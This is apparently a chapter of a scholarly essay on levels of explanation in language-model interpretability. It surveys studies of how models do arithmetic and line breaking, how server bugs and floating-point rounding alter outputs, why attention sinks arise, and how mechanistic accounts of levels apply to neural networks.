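McCoy and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS's codes for unseen pairings of fillers and roles in five of six tasks, but not in arithmetic. This is surprising, because adding digit by digit is about as symbolic as a procedure can be. Several teams have studied how language models add internally, and they mostly found methods other than adding digits and carrying.

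### Two paths to 95

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable component trained to approximate them, then draw an attribution graph of the features that lead to the answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. The first uses features for rough sizes ("something near 36", "something near 60") to activate a feature for sums near 92. The second uses features for the last digits, 6 and 9, to activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is enough to pick out 95.

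The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in an addition table, and Haiku also uses it outside written sums. For example, it is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count the years since 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

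When the Anthropic researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before and no carrying step. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that Haiku described a sound method, but not the one it used. The Anthropic researchers think it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do them.

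An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and anything the replacement component misses goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. The experiments are good evidence that both paths contribute to the answer 95, but they don't show how much of Haiku's arithmetic works this way.

### Rotations or rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99: GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%). They found that the models encode each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* sits at an angle of 360° × *n*/*T*, so positions repeat every *T* numbers, and adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum.

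| Period of the circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less full turns | What the result determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The largest circle would be enough to identify a number if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the smallest circle, 95 is directly opposite both 94 and 96. With some noise, the circle with period 100 gives a number's rough size and the circle with period 10 gives its last digit. This resembles the two paths in Haiku, though the studies concern different models.

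To check whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and, as the model ran, replaced the new number's activation with the fitted helix's point for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

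In GPT-J, attention heads first copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons (the units inside the feed-forward blocks) were enough for GPT-J to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

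The evidence is weakest for the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model relies on identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. They showed that helices for the two numbers go in and a helix for the sum comes out, and they inferred the rotation between them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron active for 226 − 68 = 158, for instance, responds whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer usually gains the most overall. The researchers call this a bag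 of heuristics, and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise the answers.

Most of their figures are for Llama3-8B. The attention heads and feed-forward blocks they identified account for 96% of the model's performance on sums it gets right. In the later half of the network, 200 neurons per layer are enough for each operation, and the researchers assigned 91% of these to a type of heuristic they had defined. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that heuristic applies to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less.

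These numbers are less direct evidence for the heuristics than they may seem. The 96% measures how well the chosen components work with their real activations, regardless of what they compute. The 91% is a share of neurons, not of behaviour, and a neuron could be assigned a type even if it matched the pattern only moderately well. The heuristics also don't explain which sums the model gets wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to those sums than to the others, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less. Predicting an error would require knowing how much each neuron contributes as well as which heuristics apply.

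The two accounts can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active when the result is even follows a simple rule and also has a period of 2. The disagreement is about whether such neurons work independently or as parts of an organised calculation.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months around a circle and could have moved six steps along it from August. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems, Llama gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never a month. Its answers also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both lead to March. Even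 for month questions that Llama had got wrong, 63% of these transfers produced the right sum, so the mistake often came in converting the sum to a month.

Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward block. When the researchers disabled them, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they disabled the rest of the block instead, accuracy was still 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output can be drawn as an arrow in the plane of its group's circle, with a length that depends on the two numbers being added. The arrows in a group add up to one that points at the answer. The group with period 2 has only two neurons. Disabling both made neighbouring answers more likely, which are odd when the correct answer is even and even when it is odd.

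This also fills in part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward blocks multiplies two readings of the activation. For months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take each reading mainly from a different number, which could provide products such as cos *a* cos *b*. But in ordinary addition, all 28 mix the two numbers in both readings, so it is still unclear whether Llama uses that formula.

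Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that many of the apparent heuristics are parts of one calculation. But they looked closely at one layer of one model doing addition, while Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations and many layers, so subtraction and division may still depend on a looser collection of rules.

### What is true at each level

At the semantic level, one can say that Haiku knows 36 + 59 is 95, and that some of its internal states represent the size of the sum and others its last digit. The first statement predicts the answer without specifying a method. Haiku's own explanation specifies a method, which makes it a false claim about the symbolic level.

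The path for the last digit fits a symbolic description well because it uses ten discrete items and a table that gives the same result in a sum, a column of figures or a citation. The path for size fits less well because "near 36" and "near 40" overlap, and a rule about them would need a cutoff for "near".

Llama's circles match the schoolbook description of addition even less. A child who adds 6 and 9 writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens. On the circle with period 10, the same sum goes past a full turn, and the full turn drops out. No carry is needed because the circle with period 100 adds the whole numbers separately. That circle represents both digits with one angle, so it has no separate part for the 9 in 95.

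Only a description at the physical level explains why disabling two particular neurons makes Llama confuse odd and even answers.

### Knowing when a line is full

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found a similar geometry in a task that doesn't look like arithmetic: how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A person can see how much room is left, but Haiku receives only tokens, which vary in how many characters they contain. In one prompt, the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku should start a new line. In tests with widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

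When Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The researchers see the curve as a compromise, because a separate direction for every count would take up too much space and a single straight line would not keep the counts distinct enough. A linear probe can read the current count almost perfectly from an early layer, but that accuracy does not show that Haiku stores the count along a single direction.

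They also found ten features that cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that fire when the animal is in a particular location.

Attention heads then compare the count with the line width, which also lies on a curve. They rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count matches best with a width larger by a certain amount. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left on the line.

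Haiku represents the length of the next word and its estimate of the space left on the current line of text in nearly perpendicular subspaces of the activation. If we plot the two quantities against each other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that are too long, so a weighted sum is enough to decide whether to start a new line.

Interventions confirm that the curve affects where Haiku breaks lines. In the example above, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token should have been a line break.

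A short symbolic paraphrase of all this is that Haiku starts a new line if the count, plus one for the space, plus the length of the next word is greater than the width. This paraphrase includes the right variables and correctly predicts how Haiku's choice should change if someone changes the count. Researchers could use it as the high-level model in a test of causal abstraction, since the variables in such a model can be numbers.

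However, the symbolic description leaves out how Haiku makes the comparison. The numeral 42 doesn't look more like 43 than like 90, but Haiku's activations for 42 and 43 characters are close together, and the attention heads depend on this closeness. Pylyshyn warned that the representation of a larger distance need not be larger. In Haiku, though, interventions confirm that part of the representation's structure matches the structure of what it represents.

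The paraphrase also leaves out errors. Probes for the count are typically off by about 5 characters, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of noise in the code. The features cover wider stretches at higher counts, so Haiku probably confuses 142 with 145 more easily than 22 with 25, although the rule treats both pairs alike. The rule also gives no reason to expect the illusions the researchers found, in which certain character sequences misdirect the attention heads and disrupt Haiku's judgement of where the line should end.

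Other ordered quantities don't always take this form. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity locally from the tokens. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

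### Several mechanisms for one task

Haiku's use of two paths to reach 95 may be typical of language models. Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that general procedures and shallow shortcuts coexist in the same model. Near the end of a game, for example, the Othello network described earlier seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares are left.

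Their later paper distinguishes two forms of this arrangement. In the first, several paths are each too weak to produce an answer alone but produce one together, as in Haiku's addition. In the second, a model has several circuits that can each do the whole task. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task with the rest of the model masked. Each search penalised connections that earlier searches had used, and the researchers still found several circuits with little overlap.

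Queloz and Beckmann warn that when a circuit researchers understand is inactive on some inputs, the model may still be using another sound method there. They also warn that a crude shortcut may be part of a larger procedure that is accurate. The second warning applies to the bag of heuristics, because many imprecise rules can together narrow an answer down to one number, though this doesn't show that they do so reliably.

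The masking experiments are weaker evidence than the addition study because a circuit that can do a task when everything else is switched off may contribute little when the whole model is running. Even tiny networks contain many such circuits. Evidence from intact models is better. In GPT-2 Small, if researchers disable an attention head that copies a name into the answer, heads in later layers partly take over.

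Parallel mechanisms are harder to describe in symbols when their outputs conflict. Queloz and Beckmann describe work on a circuit that correctly detects, from form alone, whether a syllogism is valid. Other mechanisms respond to the plausibility of the statements and can outweigh this circuit. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" than one about apples and fruit.

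A rule of logic describes the first circuit well, but predicting what the model will say also requires knowing how strongly each mechanism affects the output. Rai and colleagues found something similar when models had to balance parentheses. Amplifying the more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already contained a good method, but it had too little effect on their output. In Smolensky's picture, a symbolic rule approximates the numerical behaviour of the whole network. Here a rule can describe one part of the model almost exactly and still predict the model's answers poorly.

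### When is it still an algorithm?

A defender of symbolic explanation could reply that these are all still algorithms, because adding angles is a procedure and so is rotating one curve to compare it with another. This seems right for the adder in Llama, which takes two numbers, treats every pair the same way, and works for months and hours as well as ordinary sums.

But an algorithm need not be symbolic in the sense used here, which requires discrete items and rules that depend on the items' form. Llama's adder can combine any number with any other, so its items are recombinable, but the operation depends on how far along a circle each number lies. The reply therefore justifies keeping the algorithmic level but doesn't show that this level consists of symbols.

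A more ambitious version of the reply allows symbols to be present to some degree. Cognitive scientists call these gradient symbols, and a state that contains several is a blend. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each item in their tensor products was either fully present or absent, but they note that other methods use weighted sums, in which a weight might reflect the model's confidence that something is present. Haiku's character count fits this idea because two neighbouring features are usually active at once, and the weights of ten features are enough to reconstruct the curve for all 150 counts.

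A theory of blends has to explain what the weights mean. On the circle with period 10, 0 and 5 lie on opposite sides, so half of the vector for 0 plus half of the vector for 5 gives the centre. The number 2.5 would lie on the edge, a quarter of the way round. The equal blend therefore differs from the code for 2.5, and it might represent uncertainty about whether 0 or 5 is correct. On a straight line, "0 or 5" and "2.5" would have the same code. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the character count similarly, treating the position on the curve as Haiku's estimate and the length of the vector as its confidence.

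The claim that a model uses an algorithm over continuous values is informative only if it specifies particular variables and operations, and if experiments could show it is wrong. Every network, even an untrained one, runs some algorithm, since its layers multiply and add in a fixed order. Every possible activation is also a blend of directions, because any list of *n* numbers is a weighted sum of *n* independent directions.

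Some of the addition studies meet this standard. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, a scrambled helix and a polynomial could have worked as well as the real helix, but they didn't. If Llama had moved around a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 would have ended at the same point, but its answers distinguished them.

The bag of heuristics has not been tested as directly, because Nikankin and colleagues defined their heuristic types after looking at the neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies how models answer questions about which of two quantities is larger. Before looking inside a model, the researchers derive several candidate explanations from the task itself, including the correct rule for comparing quantities. They then measure how well each one predicts the model's answers and how well it matches the model under interventions.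 This kind of comparison could show that the correct rule explains the model better than the heuristics do.

The length of a description also matters, since a list of every neuron's behaviour would be accurate but would explain very little. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula describes each neuron with 27 adjustable numbers instead of 10,000 separate values, one for each sum, but it preserves only about three-quarters of the performance those neurons provide. That may be enough to explain how GPT-J adds, but predicting which sums it will get wrong may require the part that the formula leaves out.

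## Behaviour explained by numbers, code and hardware

Some of a language model's errors come from the software and chips that run it, rather than from anything the network has learned. Pylyshyn gives the example of a computer that runs a model of the economy. If the forecast is wrong, people normally look for an explanation in the economics, but they have to mention the program if it has a bug, or the electronics if the power fails.

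For language models too, we move to a lower level of explanation when we can't state the regularity at the level above. This happens most often when something breaks, because a higher-level description holds only when the machinery below it works. "The software finds the most likely tokens" describes a working system well, but it can't explain why the software sometimes misses one.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

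In August and early September 2025, many people noticed that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of the requests at first, but reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

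The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai greeting partway through, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The stray Thai looks much like the Russian answers that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 gave to English prompts, but the Russian was explained by content, while the Thai had nothing to do with what Claude represented. Pylyshyn's test for the Morse code box keeps the wiring and changes the message. To tell such cases apart, one can reverse the test by keeping the weights and the prompt and changing the server. If the Thai disappears, its cause lies below the level of the network.

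The third fault involved the last steps in producing a token. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. The software then keeps the most likely tokens, typically until their probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one at random, weighted by probability. To find the most likely tokens, it has to compare probabilities held on many chips, which takes time. Anthropic therefore used a faster, approximate method, which was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely tokens.

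This fault began with a mismatch between number formats. The model computed probabilities in bf16, which uses 16 bits for each number, but the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. In a simplified example, the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4005, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4005 and another searches for a token whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the search misses the likeliest token.

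In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the likeliest token sometimes dropped out in this way, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes. (The batch size is the number of requests that the chips process together.)

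Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the method leaves out "Paris". The software has to choose another token, and the model continues from the text with that token in it, so one selection error can affect the rest of the answer. But Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which Anthropic gives as one reason its evaluations missed the problem.

A search for features would have missed it too. The selection error happens after the last layer, so the activations that made "Paris" the likeliest token could be normal. Researchers might notice unusual activations at the next position, where the model processes the wrong word, but those would be effects of the fault. They might also see nothing wrong on their own machines, because the code that reproduced the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations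 ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

The explanation of the third fault involves a compiler, two number formats and a batch size, but not a broken chip. Like the calculator's register size, these belong to what Pylyshyn called the architecture, which lies below any rule the model has learned. Anthropic fixed the fault at the same level, by selecting the most likely tokens exactly and doing more of the steps in 32 bits.

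### Different answers to the same prompt

Models can give inconsistent answers even when nothing is broken. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If we add the two 4s first, we get 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and small differences in one layer carry over to the next.

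The reason the order varies is less obvious. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of the parallel parts of a computation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by an AI company, rejects this common explanation. When the company's researchers repeated a matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result every time. They found that the order depends on the batch size, because the software divides a calculation among the chip's cores differently depending on how much work there is. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user cannot see or control.

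Thinking Machines measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the best version of this software was slower, taking 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

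The variation can change test results as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 setups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, across the setups. The fp32 format uses 32 bits, while fp16 and bf16 both use 16, and bf16 keeps fewer significant digits than fp16.

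| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which give an early difference more time to grow. The first model's answers in bf16 also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 percentage points is about three problems, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

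Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 predictions by a small Qwen model in fp16 when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed 62 times. Every change occurred where the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of the predictions.

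They also found that the smallest error was exactly 8 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, and 8,192 times as large in fp16 as in fp32. These ratios follow from the precision of the formats. After the leading 1, bf16 keeps 7 binary digits, fp16 keeps 10 and fp32 keeps 23, which gives ratios of 2³ = 8 and 2¹³ = 8,192. Batch size, position in the text and the model's uncertainty had little effect on the typical size of the error, but whether any error occurred could depend on the exact dimensions of the job. With texts of 384 tokens, about 54% of the predictions showed some error in batches of 8 or 16, and none did in batches of 32.

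The answers about Feynman therefore need explanations at more than one level. What the model has learned explains why it continued with "Queens" or "New York City" and not "Paris". Rounding explains why the answer varied, and the number of other people using the server helps explain which version a particular person got.

### Attention with nowhere useful to go

A formula explains one widespread pattern inside language models. In many models, a large number of attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, even if it only marks where the text starts. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

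An attention head turns its scores into weights with a function called softmax. If token *j* has the score *s*ⱼ, its weight is

e^(*s*ⱼ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + … + e^(*s*ₙ)).

These weights always add up to one. Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, but none of the four tokens it can attend to is an apostrophe. If all four get the same score, each has a weight of 0.25, and the head adds a mixture of irrelevant information to the model's running total. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But if the first token's score is 5 higher than the others, it gets 98% of the weight. If the vector the head copies from this token is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation of sinks.

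*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a real head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. The paper then proves that a simplified version of the task requires a sink. In this version, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model does this with a small enough error, it must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it attended to ordinary tokens at those positions, it would have to turn them into vectors close to zero, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position.

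Ran-Milo also replaced softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't make the weights add up to one. The new models learned the task without a sink. This is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes sinks in this task, but it doesn't show that every sink in a language model is there to switch off a head. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proposes that training pushes softmax towards putting all the weight on one item, which could produce sinks even where they have no function.

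Tokens that act as sinks often also have massive activations, in which a few entries of the token's vector are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how these arise. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The fourth, a feed-forward block, adds the huge values. The running total carries them through the network until the 62nd block cancels them by adding matching values with the opposite sign. For the affected entries, the fourth block multiplies two readings of its input taken along nearly the same direction, so its output grows with the square of the input along that direction.

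Massive activations are connected to sinks by the formula that rescales each token's activation to a fixed length before every block. If we rescale (1000, 2, −3, 1) and (1000, −1, 4, 2) to length 1, both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0). Every later block therefore receives nearly the same input from a token with a massive activation, whatever the text is about, and attention heads can use that token as a fixed target.

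However, sinks don't depend on massive activations. Sun and colleagues could suppress the massive activations and keep the sinks by changing how the model rescales its activations. They report that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. This need not conflict with Ran-Milo's theorem, which covers one task and doesn't establish how much a language model needs heads that perform that task.

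Several designs relax the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one. One adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax formula. If four tokens then all score −5, their attention weights add up to less than 0.03, so the head can stay almost inactive without a sink. *Softpick* (2025) describes this method and proposes another modified softmax that reduces both sinks and massive activations without adding parameters.

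Another design, gated attention, multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can be close to zero. Ran-Milo lists it among the designs without sinks, but *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that 124-million-parameter models with only a gate still had a sink on the first token. When the researchers added a phantom position with no token behind it, the heads' unused attention went there instead, so the sink moved but did not disappear.

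Heads of any of these designs could follow the rule "respond to apostrophes and otherwise do nothing". The rule explains when a head is active, but only the softmax formula explains why an inactive head appears to attend strongly to the first token. A researcher who treated attention as a sign of importance would conclude that the first token matters to nearly everything the model writes.

### What a complete record leaves out

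A complete record of a model's weights, activations, code, number formats and batch sizes would let someone reproduce every output exactly, but it would not contain any generalisations about those outputs.

Pylyshyn made this argument about ordinary computers. A description of a computer's circuits is true, but it doesn't capture the regularities that remain when the same program runs on a machine with a different design. He argued that we need a description in symbols to capture those.

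In the Feynman experiment, two runs that both continue with "Queens" can differ in the last digits of thousands of activations because their batches had different sizes. The record doesn't show that these differences are unimportant, or that a reader would notice the difference between "Queens" and "New York City". Similarly, a record of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation would include every multiplication that leads to a line break, but someone would still have to discover that Haiku starts a new line when the next word doesn't fit.

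This objection applies to treating the record as an explanation, not to the physical level or the architecture, which have generalisations of their own. The eightfold difference between bf16 and fp16, for example, can be stated without mentioning what the model is writing about.

One possible reply is that prediction is enough for some purposes. Pylyshyn argued that it is not enough for psychology, since we can predict very accurately how a person who falls off a building will accelerate without learning anything about the person's mind. But engineers often have narrower aims. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe MarginGate, which recalculates a token only when the top two scores are close. With Llama-3.1-8B, it made whole answers reproducible by rechecking about 19% of the tokens. It works without any account of what the tokens mean or why the model prefers them.

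Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained small models to keep their top two scores further apart. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The penalty they used depends only on the gap between the two scores, not on which token is right.

Prediction may be enough for reproducing answers or finding faulty servers. It is less useful for questions about prompts that nobody has tried. The weights yield a prediction only when someone runs the model on a specific prompt, so finding out whether any prompt leads to a certain behaviour could mean running an endless number of them. A rule about when Haiku breaks a line, however, applies to untried texts too, although it will be wrong about some of them.

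## Rival accounts of what makes an explanation mechanistic

Haiku starts a new line when the next word doesn't fit. This rule predicts what Haiku will do with untested texts, but it doesn't describe how Haiku does it. Researchers who want to describe how models do things call their field mechanistic interpretability. Philosophers of science had worked out what a mechanistic explanation is well before language models existed, mostly by studying biology. The people who now apply their ideas to neural networks disagree about what such an explanation has to contain and whether a network has only one. Others think the most useful explanations of networks don't describe mechanisms.

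### Parts within wholes

In the best-known definition, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, an electrical impulse reaches the end of the first cell, tiny sacs there release a chemical, and the chemical crosses a gap and binds to receptors on the second cell. The sacs, the chemical and the receptors are entities, while releasing, crossing and binding are activities. Their organisation matters too, because receptors on the wrong side of the gap would not pass the signal on.

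*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mechanistic explanations with models that only describe. A tide table, for instance, can predict high water to the minute without mentioning the moon. Someone who knows the mechanism also knows what to change to get a different result.

Craver later used mechanisms to define levels. One thing is a level below another if it is one of the parts whose activities make up what the other does. When a mouse learns its way through a maze, the hippocampus, a brain region, builds a map of the maze. Nerve cells in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and receptors in those cells open to let charged particles in. Each thing in this series is part of the one before it. Craver tests whether something is a part of a whole by changing each and looking for an effect on the other. Blocking the receptors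 should make the mouse worse at learning the maze, and putting the mouse in the maze should make the receptors more active.

These levels exist only within a single mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether a receptor in the hippocampus is on the same level as a valve in the heart. The lowest level is also no more the real explanation than any other. Williams and colleagues note that a neuron's firing can count as a simple activity at one level and, one level down, have its own mechanism in the opening and closing of ion channels.

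Marr's three levels, by contrast, all describe the same thing. The digit-by-digit procedure is how the calculator adds, not a part of its addition. But the circuit that drives the display is a part of the calculator, and we can ask all three of Marr's questions about it too.

### One attention head, two kinds of level

Both kinds of level apply to the circuit in GPT-2 Small that identifies who receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads in the circuit detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name into the answer.

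| | What it computes | Steps | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Who receives the drink | Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other | All the weights and activations |
| One head that copies names | Which name to put forward as the next token | Attend to a name, copy it | That head's weights and activations |

Each step down the table moves from a whole to one of its parts, as in Craver's scheme, while the entries within a row describe the same object in different ways, as in Marr's.

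"This head attends to a name and copies it" describes steps, so it belongs at the algorithmic level. Someone who mixes up the two schemes may instead assign any finding about a head to the implementation level because a head is a small component. Ku and colleagues placed induction heads at that level. Misplacing a finding this way can make researchers think they know nothing about the algorithm when they have already found one of its steps.

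They may also expect the finding to be more fragile than it is. Hu and colleagues cite two studies in which algorithms stayed much the same across training, tasks and model sizes, although the components that carried them out changed. After more training, a different head may copy the name, in which case it would still be true that some head copies it.

People can mistake findings about large objects for high-level findings. For example, the average length of a model's activation vectors is a fact about the whole model, but it belongs at the physical level because it is stated in the vocabulary of numbers.

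The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. To find out whether a head is a working part, researchers often remove it, which is one half of Craver's test. But other parts of the network can compensate, and Hu and colleagues add that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. They compare this with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, while permanent damage to it disrupts song only for a while. The sudden change also disturbs other regions that depend on this one. A large effect may therefore include disruption to other parts, and a part may contribute even if removing it has little effect. To find out which steps a head carries out, researchers need interventions that change particular information, as in tests of causal abstraction.

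Distributed representations are another problem for Craver's account. A receptor is a separate object with its own location, but two directions in a network can involve the same thousands of units. A direction can still count as a part if researchers can change the value along it without changing the rest. But which directions meet this condition depends on the translation researchers use, so it is not obvious that a network has a fixed set of parts to discover.

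### Whether a network contains its own explanation

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that AI researchers should look for mechanisms as life scientists do, by coordinating many experimental methods and revising their theories as results come in. This advice seems sound, but using several methods helps only if they don't all go wrong in the same way, and many popular ones appear to share a serious fault.

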